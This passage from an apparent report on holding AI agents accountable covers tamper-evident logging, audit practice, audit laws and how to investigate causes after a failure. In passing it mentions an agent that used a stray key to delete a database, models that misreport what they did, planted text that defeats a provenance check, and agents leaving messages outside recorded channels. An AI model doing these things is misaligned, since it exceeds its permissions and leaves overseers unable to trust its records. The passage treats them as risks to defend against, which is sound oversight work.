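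The log is now consistent again, so the auditor's program would find nothing wrong. Only somebody who had kept a copy of 51d8 could expose the change. The same is true if the engineer deletes entry 4, because the first three entries still form a valid chain. A hash chain therefore protects a log only if someone regularly stores the latest code where the log's keeper can't reach it. If the retailer does this every hour, the engineer has at most an hour to rewrite entries unnoticed.

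Digital signatures help, provided the engineer doesn't have the signing key. An intruder who takes over the logging system can get the key and sign false entries from then on, but can't alter entries without detection if their codes are already stored elsewhere. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the integrity checks in Amazon's cloud logging service rely on trusting Amazon as the operator, which doesn't work if the operator is a party to the dispute. The retailer is a party to this dispute, so the customers and suppliers who lost $120,000 have little reason to trust a log that it stores, signs and checks by itself.

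### Proving one entry among a million

To check one entry in a hash chain against the latest code, an outsider has to recalculate the code for every later entry. The retailer would therefore have to hand over much of its log, including entries about other customers. A Merkle tree lets the outsider check the entry without that disclosure.

If the log has eight entries, the program calculates a code for each. It joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four codes. It repeats this to get two, and then one, called the root. The root depends on all eight entries, so changing any entry changes the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the retailer supplies entry 3 and three codes: the code of entry 4, the joint code of entries 1 and 2, and the joint code of entries 5 to 8. Without seeing the other seven entries, the outsider calculates the code of entry 3, combines it with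 the three supplied codes in order and checks that the result matches the root.

Each doubling of the log adds only one code to the proof, so a log of a million entries, or about 20 doublings, needs about 20 codes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. Real systems use somewhat longer proofs. According to *Right to History* (2026), one well-known design needed 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. Public logs known as Certificate Transparency already use the same method to protect the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Those logs also offer proofs that today's version still contains everything in yesterday's. As long as outsiders compare roots, the retailer couldn't show one log to its auditors and another to its customers.

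As with the chain, somebody else has to hold the result. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes storing only the root in a trusted place, which takes little space because the root is a single code however long the log becomes.

Neither method can reveal an event that nobody logged. The PocketOS agent used a stray key to delete a database, and a logging program attached only to its approved tools would have missed that request. The methods also can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If the helper program looked at the wrong database, the chain will still preserve the program's statement that the table was unused. Signatures added to an old log protect it only from the moment of signing and can't show what happened to it before.

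The software around the model should write the log, because the model can misreport what it did. An attacker can also plant text that looks like a record. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of a simple check on where information had come from. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The testers solved this by matching each result to the request that produced it and ignoring any claims in the text. The retailer can also compare the agent's log with the database's log, which a different program writes. If the database's log lists a deletion that the agent's log lacks, somebody should find out why.

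### Evidence that such records are practical

Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three tools they built themselves. They acknowledge this and say that independent replication would strengthen their case. They examined only open-source systems and haven't yet audited any deployed agent on all five conditions.

Nian and colleagues' scanner, Agent Audit, reported 617 security findings in the code of six open-source agent projects and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues reason that projects with such basic weaknesses are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't measure record-keeping, and a project can check its inputs carefully and still log nothing. The findings are also better read as warnings than as proven faults, because scanners raise false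 alarms. When a later version of Agent Audit examined OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 as probable false positives. That proportion may not apply to the six projects, because most of the dismissed findings reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its extensions.

The second tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs. It then allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks that the researchers had compiled, wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. For the retailer's 400 requests a day, that would mean about three seconds of delay and about five false alarms.

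These figures are for the whole firewall, including the scan of each call, so they overstate the effect of logging alone. A program that only writes signed records doesn't block anything, so it can't block a legitimate call by mistake. Shah and Kathrotia report that the hash-chained log in *Agent Flight Recorder* added about 48 microseconds per event, less than a hundredth of Aegis's delay. Delay is therefore a weak reason for companies to leave their agents' logs unprotected.

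The third tool is for cases where logs are missing. When several agents write a document together, it slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, it scored only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent at identifying the agents, but the other methods they tried scored 0 to 4.2 per cent.

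This method would be of limited use to the retailer. The agents must use it from the start, so it can't help a company that didn't prepare. It shows who wrote a passage, but not whether anyone broke a rule, and a deleted table leaves no passage to examine. Nian and colleagues say that it is no substitute for good logging.

### Legal duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that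 led to a match and the people who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. With an agent, the retailer might hold the log of database commands while the provider holds the model's reasoning, and each would have to keep only the part it controls.

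These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July and set new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

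The retailer's agent probably won't fall under these articles even then, because deleting old database tables isn't on the list. It would fall under them if the retailer also had it rank job applicants. Data protection law does apply to the customer table, and Chappidi and colleagues note that the GDPR requires organisations to keep records of how they process personal data. But those records describe kinds of processing and their purposes, so they wouldn't show which program deleted the table at 14:07.

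Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that Article 12 omits, and their slow progress was a major reason for the postponement. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting a standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. A company designing its logs now should check whether a final version exists and whether the EU has formally recognised it, since following a recognised standard creates a presumption of compliance. Meanwhile, engineers use conventions such as OpenTelemetry, an open format for tracing what software does. Shah and Kathrotia find that its version for AI covers times, components and tool calls, but omits how far the agent should trust each source, what a summary left out and how often the agent used an approval. A company that adopts it fully could therefore still be unable to answer the questions above.

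### What records cost

Storing a log costs little if it contains mostly codes and identifiers. Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per record. If each of the retailer's 400 daily requests generated 20 records, the log would grow by about 4 megabytes a day, or 1.5 gigabytes a year. Full copies of what the agent read take more space, and screenshots take far more. A thousand screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

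Privacy is a better reason to keep less. If the agent reads the customer table and the log records everything the agent reads, the log becomes a second copy of 40,000 people's details, and more engineers can probably open the log than the table. Under data protection law, organisations should collect only what they need and delete it when they no longer need it. Chappidi and colleagues observe that organisations tend instead to collect widely at first and narrow down later.

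Providers also limit how long they keep data. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it found breaches of its rules. Some customers have agreements under which a provider stores nothing. If a customer of the retailer complained after two months, the provider might no longer have the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard period that companies extend when an investigation begins, and longer periods for agents with riskier tasks or tools, which would seem to include an agent with permission to delete live tables.

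The retailer can ease the conflict by storing the full text separately, encrypted, and putting only its code in the chain. It can then delete the text when deletion is due without breaking the chain. Short items such as names need a code that also depends on a secret key, since otherwise anyone could hash a list of likely names and look for matches. Once the text is deleted, the code can still confirm a copy that somebody else kept, but the text can't be recovered from the code.

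Logs can also leak secrets. An agent's commands may include passwords and access keys, and a log that copies them gives an intruder, or another agent, the sort of stray key that was used to destroy PocketOS's database. The retailer should remove credentials before writing an entry to the log, because removing them later would break the chain. Companies also worry about commercial secrets. One person in the survey by Chappidi and colleagues feared that leaked records could help competitors, and another feared that a cloud provider might use the records for its own purposes.

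In that survey of 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems, 47 per cent said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. One respondent described an "Orwellian feeling", and others mentioned colleagues who became depressed or less focused. A log of the retailer's agent would contain every request that employees type and how many seconds a reviewer spends on each approval. The owner needs those times to find out whether anyone reads the prompts, but a manager could use them to push reviewers to work faster, which would defeat the purpose. The retailer should decide who may see such figures and what for before it starts logging.

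Of the 58 people who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive, and some said colleagues had become more careful. The participants, recruited online, mostly had no more than five years' experience and described algorithmic systems in general rather than agents, so the percentages are a rough guide at best. They still suggest that keeping records itself changes an organisation.

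People also shape records to protect themselves. In the same survey, 23 participants said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One reported that people had made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and reversed them after the audit. A hash chain would help against this trick, because both the changes and the reversals would remain in the log.

It is much less useful against someone who writes a flattering entry in the first place. If the retailer requires a reason for each approval, reviewers may learn to type "confirmed unused" every time, and managers may prefer such a log to one that shows how little reviewers checked. Review times can expose this, since nobody can properly check 40,000 customer records in four seconds.

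## Auditing software before and during use

Records of an agent's work are of little use until someone compares them with a standard, which is an auditor's job. The auditor sets a criterion (a statement of what should happen), gathers evidence of what does happen, compares the two, and reports the result to someone who can act on it.

For the retailer's clean-up agent, the criterion might be that it never deletes a live table without a person's approval. The evidence would include the agent's log, the database's own log and the list of the agent's permissions. The auditor could check every deletion in the database's log for a matching approval. She should report to somebody above the agent's owner, such as the board's audit committee, because she is also examining the owner's work.

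The criterion for an audit is easy to neglect. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) observes that American and European laws require audits of AI but often don't clearly define what an audit is. The question "Is the agent safe?" doesn't specify anything definite to test, so an auditor could give whatever answer her client wants.

### Process, behaviour and controls

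An audit of the process examines how people built and approved the software, including who asked for it, who tested it, and who decided that it could reach live data. An audit of behaviour gives the software tasks and checks what it does. An audit of controls examines the organisation around the software, including who can widen the agent's permissions and whether a revoked credential stops working. The retailer needs all three because an agent can misread a table name even when its development and approval were fully documented, and passing every test doesn't prevent it from doing harm if any engineer can give it more access.

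The auditors may be employees or outsiders, and employees usually see more. As Raji, Smart and colleagues point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), outsiders can often only send inputs to a model and study the outputs, because companies protect training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets. Internal auditors can examine this material and step in before launch. But they work for the company they are auditing, and Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, accept that this makes it hard to stay objective.

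### The five stages of an internal audit

Raji and colleagues propose an internal audit in five stages, each with its own documents.

1. Scoping. The auditors find out what the system is for, which principles the company claims to follow and who could come to harm. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, and barely touch the system itself.
2. Mapping. They list everyone who worked on the system and interview them. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail so that people can deal with the worst first.
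3. Artifact collection. They check that the expected documents exist. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and performance, and a datasheet, which describes where the training data came from. If a document is missing, the auditors may make the engineers write it.
4. Testing. They try to make the system fail in the ways the analysis predicted, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
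5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan of repairs with the engineers. They file everything in a design history, an idea from the medical device industry, so that somebody can later reconstruct the main decisions.

At the retailer, auditors should have asked during scoping why a clean-up tool needed access to live data. Their map would have included the engineer who connected the database, and "mistakes the live database for the test copy" would have been an obvious entry in their list of failures. They could then have given the agent two databases with nearly identical names and watched what it did.

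The paper illustrates the method with two invented projects. One is a smile detector that triggers the camera in a photo booth. The auditors find that the detector works less well for some groups of people, and the engineers might retrain it on more varied faces before launch. The other is a tool that screens families for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The auditors might recommend delaying or cancelling the tool. Because both projects are invented, they show how the method is supposed to work but not how many faults it finds. Raji and colleagues also leave open how a company should choose which systems to audit and how well a system must perform to pass.

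Their audit is voluntary, takes place mostly before launch and produces a report for the company itself. Since then, legislators have begun to demand outside checks. Cooley (2026), a law firm, says that regulators used to accept a company's own account of its risk management but increasingly want proof that the risk management works. The firm compares this to the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act imposes on very large online platforms. Software also changes more after launch than it used to. If the retailer's provider replaces the agent's model every few months, the testing stage has to be repeated each time.

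### Testing a clerk and testing a program

Financial auditors have long had to check work that people and software share. Raji and colleagues recount that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures and worked "around the computer". The need to audit the systems directly grew in the 1970s, after a corporate scandal and a new law on corrupt practices.

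The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 2201* covers controls over financial reporting, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. Suppose a retailer must match each supplier's invoice to an order before paying it. If a clerk does the matching, the auditor has to find out whether he knows how to do it, has the authority to reject an invoice, and was as careful in December as in May. She therefore draws a sample of invoices from across the year and repeats his check on each.

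AS 2201 ranks the tests an auditor can use. Asking people gives the weakest evidence, followed by watching them work and inspecting documents, and performing the control again gives the strongest. Asking alone is not enough to show that a control works. By the same principle, an auditor shouldn't accept an AI agent's own description of how it chooses tables.

If a program matches the invoices, the auditor can save a lot of work. The standard notes that entirely automated controls generally don't break down through human failure, so it allows a strategy called benchmarking. The auditor tests the program once to establish a baseline. In later years she doesn't have to repeat those tests to conclude that the program still works, as long as she verifies that it hasn't changed and keeps testing the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations.

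A baseline is valid only for a limited time. AS 2201 sets no fixed period, but Protiviti (2022), a consultancy, says three years is generally considered appropriate. An unchanged program can stop working because its surroundings change. The standard gives the example of a control that was designed for a file with only positive amounts and fails once somebody posts a credit. It also mentions a program that calculates interest correctly only if its table of rates is correct.

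The standard also warns auditors not to infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. Similarly, six months without an accident would not show that the retailer's agent is reliable, because it may not yet have encountered a table with a confusing name.

### Why benchmarking doesn't suit an AI agent

Benchmarking relies on a program repeating itself and on somebody being able to tell whether it has changed. An AI agent weakens both assumptions.

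A programmer might write a rule that sends every invoice over $10,000 to a manager. An auditor can try $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001, read the code and be fairly sure about every other amount. A learned model contains no such written boundary. If an agent correctly leaves `orders_live` alone, the auditor learns little about what it will do with `orders_old`, which the shop might still be using. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce different commands on different runs. A single success is therefore weak evidence of reliability, as it would be for a clerk.

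Changes to a rented model are also harder to detect. AS 2201 describes benchmarking as especially effective for purchased software whose vendor doesn't let customers alter the code, since such software is unlikely to change. The retailer can't alter a model it reaches over the internet either, but the vendor can do so overnight without telling anybody. An auditor of ordinary software can ask for a report of when each program was compiled. For a rented model, she can get similar evidence only if the vendor supplies it, so the retailer's contract should fix the model's version as well as require notice of changes.

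Even when the version is fixed, the agent's behaviour can change, because it also depends on its standing instructions, tools, permissions and whatever it reads, just as the interest program depends on its table of rates. An engineer who renames a table the agent reads may change what it does.

The retailer can still benchmark the fixed rules around the agent. If the database refuses any deletion that lacks an approval, the auditor can test that rule once and afterwards verify that nobody has changed it. Only the agent's choices then need continued sampling, which is a good reason to put as many limits as possible into ordinary code. The auditor should also vary the sampling, because a provider that knows the test questions could tune its agent to pass them. AS 2201 tells auditors to change the timing and type of their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

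Part of the evidence will come from the provider. Under AS 2201, an auditor may use a report from an outside service's own auditor, but must consider which period it covers, which controls that auditor tested and what the results were. A report that only describes controls is not evidence that they work. A report on last spring's model would give the retailer little evidence about the model that replaced it in July. Some reports are written on the assumption that customers apply certain controls themselves, and the customer's auditor then has to check that they do. For example, an agent's provider could easily assume that customers keep the agent away from live data.

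### How many tests are enough

If auditors have to sample an agent's choices as they would a clerk's, they need to know how large the sample should be. Suppose the agent fails on a proportion *p* of requests. It passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants an agent this bad to get through all the tests no more than 5 per cent of the time. She sets (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for *n*:

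*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

If she rounds *n* up and sees no failures in that many tests, she can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below *p*. The table also shows how many tests she needs if she allows one failure, and what each rate would mean for an agent that handles 400 requests a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests with no failures | Tests with one failure | Failures at 400 requests a day |
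|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 20 a day |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 4 a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 2 every five days |

An agent could pass 59 tests in a row and still make almost 20 mistakes a day. To be confident that it fails less than once a year, or once in 146,000 requests, the auditor would need about 437,000 tests without a failure, which is three years of the agent's normal work. Even one mistake a year is far too many when the mistake is as serious as deleting the customer table. Testing alone therefore can't justify giving the agent this power, so the retailer also needs limited permissions, delayed deletion and backups.

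The auditor should decide before testing starts how many failures she will allow. Otherwise she, or a provider keen to publish a good result, can keep adding tests until the figures look acceptable. If engineers repair the agent after a failure, she has to restart the count because she is now testing a different agent.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a provider writes 30 requests and rewords each one ten times, which makes 300 tests. If the agent always treats the ten versions alike, the 300 tests give no more information than 30 would. A clean result then rules out only failure rates above about 9.5 per cent, rather than those above 1 per cent.

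The tests must also resemble real use. An agent that succeeds on a tidy test database, where every old table has "test" in its name, may do much worse on the retailer's live database. The best test cases are probably a random sample of past requests, run against a copy of the live database.

Randomly selected tests include few of the rare cases that cause disasters. Suppose one request in a hundred involves a misleading table name, and the agent deletes the wrong table in half of those cases. Its overall failure rate is 0.5 per cent, so it would have a 22 per cent chance of passing 299 random tests. Ten tests that all use misleading names would miss the fault only about once in a thousand attempts. An auditor can use the list of predicted failures in Raji and colleagues' method to choose such targeted tests. She also needs random tests, because targeted ones can't estimate how often the agent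 fails in ordinary use.

### New York's compulsory audits of hiring software

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

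The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.7. By a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem worth investigating. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.3, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

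For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents in the autumn of 2023, as if applying for jobs. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The sample included 124 employers with no vacancy in the city at the time, but the rates were similarly low among the other 267, with 14 audits and 12 notices. Most of the employers came from a list of those that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

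Nobody can tell whether the roughly 95 per cent of these employers with missing audits broke the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer decides whether this describes its own hiring. Two companies could use identical software and have different duties because one says that its managers give the score less weight. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. A missing audit might mean that an employer broke the law, that it uses no such tool or that it considers itself exempt, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

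Discretion probably also distorted the results that employers did publish. Of 386 published impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8. Yet people in the auditing business, interviewed for a companion study, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The law made withholding an audit safer for the employers with the worst results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, whereas the city's maximum fine for a single violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

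Weak enforcement further reduced the risk to employers of not complying with New York City's law on hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but rejected candidates rarely know whether software ranked them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the ranking. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The department had examined 32 published audits and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential instances in the same 32. The department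 hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

It has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These should help it judge individual cases, but employers will still decide first whether the law covers them. The city's own use of AI has a similar weakness. Another state audit, described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

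The retailer could repeat this mistake on a smaller scale by letting each manager decide whether a program counts as an agent and needs an audit. Its auditor should compare the register of agents with the list of service accounts and ask about any account missing from the register.

### The audit laws in Illinois and California

Newer laws concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act made Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of these companies. The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

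The auditor judges a developer against its own safety framework, a document setting out how it will manage severe risks. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must evaluate whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. Akerman, another law firm, points out that California and New York already made developers publish such frameworks but had no clear way of checking that anyone followed them. The Illinois audit adds that check, but a developer that promises little in its framework will find it easier to comply, and following a framework doesn't show that the framework is good enough. Publication may discourage very weak promises, since customers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks.

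California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the official summary. The state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered people may not offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers. An auditor must not have a financial, business or employment interest that could reasonably be expected to impair her independence, and must not seek a job with a company while auditing it. She must also sign and date a statement that she followed the law's requirements. The public can report registered auditors for misconduct, and the state can investigate and remove them.

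An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final text lets an auditor start negotiating for a job with the company the day after she finishes the audit, although she may already have had that job in mind when she wrote her report. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules, presumably because their profession already regulates their independence.

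CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed a companion bill, SB 813, at the same time, which sets out how outside verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Illinois, SB 315 | California, AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must undergo an audit | Employers that use hiring software | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The law regulates auditors instead |
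| Who may do it | An independent auditor | An independent third party | A registered auditor |
| Starting date | July 2023 | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies | 1 January 2029 |
| Penalty | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General or another authority |

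The Illinois starting date comes from Wilson Sonsini, and the penalties come from a handout by Carahsoft, a software reseller. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. A critical audit summary might well worry the company more, because the law requires its publication. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, so people who are harmed can't sue under it.

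Other governments are considering similar measures. In a July note on the Illinois law, DLA Piper (2026) mentions a draft bill under which the federal government would license organisations to audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

None of these laws would require the retailer to audit its clean-up agent. If the agent runs on a large developer's model, then from 2028 the retailer may be able to read a summary of that developer's audit. It would learn whether the developer keeps its promises about severe risks, but probably not how well the model distinguishes test data from live data.

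### Independence and access

The case for outside auditors is that internal auditors depend on the retailer for their salaries, so its customers and suppliers have as little reason to trust the auditors' reports as to trust a log that only the retailer checks. The financial auditing standard AS 2201 addresses this problem by forbidding auditors to rely on the work of people who lack objectivity, however competent they are.

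Outside auditors have incentives too, because the company usually chooses and pays them. An auditor who writes harsh reports may lose clients to one who doesn't. *Null Compliance* cites research on air pollution in which both outside auditors and the companies they inspected supplied false data. California's register partly addresses this by giving auditors something to lose. A regulator could go further by assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a fund that all the companies pay into.

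Outside auditors may see too little to reach a sound conclusion. New York's law leaves auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Most employers rent their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model or training data. They can calculate impact ratios from the results but can't find out what causes a low one.

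Illinois's requirements are better as written. DLA Piper reports that the auditor must get access to all necessary materials and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Developers have good reason for such rules, since a stolen model could do great harm. But a developer could also use them to withhold embarrassing documents, and the two sides may disagree about which materials are necessary.

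If a company restricts the scope of a financial audit, AS 2201 requires the auditor to withdraw or to state that she gives no opinion. AI audits need an equivalent rule, because a report on only the parts a company chose to show can look like a clean result for the whole.

A company can also use both internal and outside auditors. Under AS 2201, outside auditors can use the work of competent and objective internal auditors, but should do more of the testing themselves as the risk rises. At the retailer, an internal team that doesn't report to the head of database operations could test the agent before launch and after every version change. Once a year, an outside auditor could repeat some of those tests, add others that nobody at the retailer has seen, and examine the deletion rules herself. She would need the database's log as well as the agent's. If the retailer refused to show her the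 database's log, she should decline to give an opinion.

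## Investigating a failure and correcting its cause

No audit can rule out an accident, so the retailer should decide in advance how to respond if its agent deletes the customer table. The investigation has to start from the agent's records, which staff can easily destroy while hurrying to reopen the shop.

### The steps of an investigation

1. Stop the software. The retailer revokes the agent's credential and pauses every copy of the same version, because the other copies have the same fault. Nobody should delete the copies yet, since they may contain evidence.
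2. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the agent's log, the database's log, the agent's instructions and whatever it read, and ask the provider to suspend its routine deletion of old data.
3. Reconstruct events. An investigator puts the actions in order and checks the agent's log against a record that a different program wrote.
4. Compare the agent's conduct with what its token, the employee's request and the retailer's rules permitted at the time.
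5. Separate the program's fault from its operators'.
6. Notify the people affected, the provider and any regulator that needs to know.
7. Correct the cause, and test the correction before restarting anything.

Customers can protect themselves only once they know about a problem, so the retailer sometimes has to notify them before it finishes investigating. It should send a short notice as soon as it suspects that anyone outside the company has lost something, and follow up with the details.

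An investigator can separate the program's fault from its operators' by asking whether a careful administrator with the same request, permissions and table names would also have deleted the customer table. If so, the retailer's arrangements were at fault, but if she would have noticed the difference, the agent was. Often both are at fault, because even a careless agent does little damage without permission to delete live tables. The agent's owner shouldn't lead the investigation, since her own decisions about permissions and testing also need explaining.

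### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Lawyers and engineers usually begin with the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. Under this test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The customer table would have survived if the agent had not issued its command, if the employee had typed a different request, or if the engineer had never connected the live database. All three acts pass the test, so the retailer can use it to identify causes but not to decide which one matters most.

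The test does not work when several causes would each have been enough. Suppose an old script and the agent both send a command to delete the table at 14:07. Without the agent's command, the script would still have deleted the table, so the agent's command fails the test. The script's command fails for the same reason, so according to the test neither command caused the loss.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system for working out responsibility when several programs, machines and people contribute to an accident. It draws on a legal test called NESS, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The agent's command and its permission to delete the table were together sufficient, and the permission would have done nothing without the command, so the command is a cause. By the same reasoning, the script's command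 is also a cause.

Audita also gives each cause a degree of responsibility, using a definition by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. In simplified form,

responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*),

where *k* is the smallest number of other acts that would have had to be different for this one to decide the outcome. For the agent and the script, *k* is 1, because each command would have been decisive if the other had been absent. Each has a responsibility of 1/2. If four programs had sent the command at once, each would have 1/4. These numbers aren't shares of the damages. The agent's command and the engineer's connection were each indispensable in the original accident, so each has a responsibility of 1 and the total is 2.

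The simple test can also fail because of timing. Suppose the script deletes the table at 14:07 and the agent's command arrives at 14:08, when there is nothing left to delete. Under the simple test, the script is not the cause, because the agent would have destroyed the table a minute later. Audita avoids this by first discarding any command whose effect never reached the outcome, which leaves the script as the cause. The retailer would still need to correct the agent, which did no damage only because the table was already gone.

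Nearly everybody at the retailer, including the finance director, failed to stop the deletion. Du and Chen treat a failure to act as a possible cause only where somebody had a duty to act. They also report duty, breach, causation and harm separately, as the law of negligence does. A reviewer who approves a deletion without reading the request has breached her duty. But if the request wrongly described the table as test data, she might have approved it even after reading it, so her breach may not have caused the loss.

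Investigators can rerun software through the same events with one detail changed, which they can't do with a person. Suppose somebody had labelled the customer table "old test data". An investigator runs the agent 100 times with that label, and it deletes the table 30 times. Without the label, it deletes the table twice in another 100 runs. Roughly 28 of every 30 deletions therefore depended on the label. Du and Chen note that a rerun can be exact only if the investigator controls the model and everything random about it. If the retailer rents the model, she gets statistical evidence like this.

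A cheaper method is to have a language model read the log and identify which agent caused the failure and at which step. On a benchmark that Du and Chen cite, the best methods of this kind identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of failures and the right step in only 14.2 per cent. Du and Chen report that Audita reduced the error to about a third of the usual method's on maths problems that several language models worked on together. It also recovered the correct answers exactly on a set of robot accidents, but Du and Chen built that set themselves. Their guarantees assume that programs influence one another only through channels that the system records. An agent breaks this assumption if it leaves messages for another agent somewhere unexpected.

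### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because it accidentally restarted a function it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events in enough detail to test each one. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. Until 2003 it used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight left the unused code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move.

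In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers already had. According to the SEC, the router sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each.

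Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits that applied, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the router, so technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made matters worse because the old Power Peg code was still on those servers and new orders now activated it there too.

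| Failure | Human control that could have helped | Software control that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
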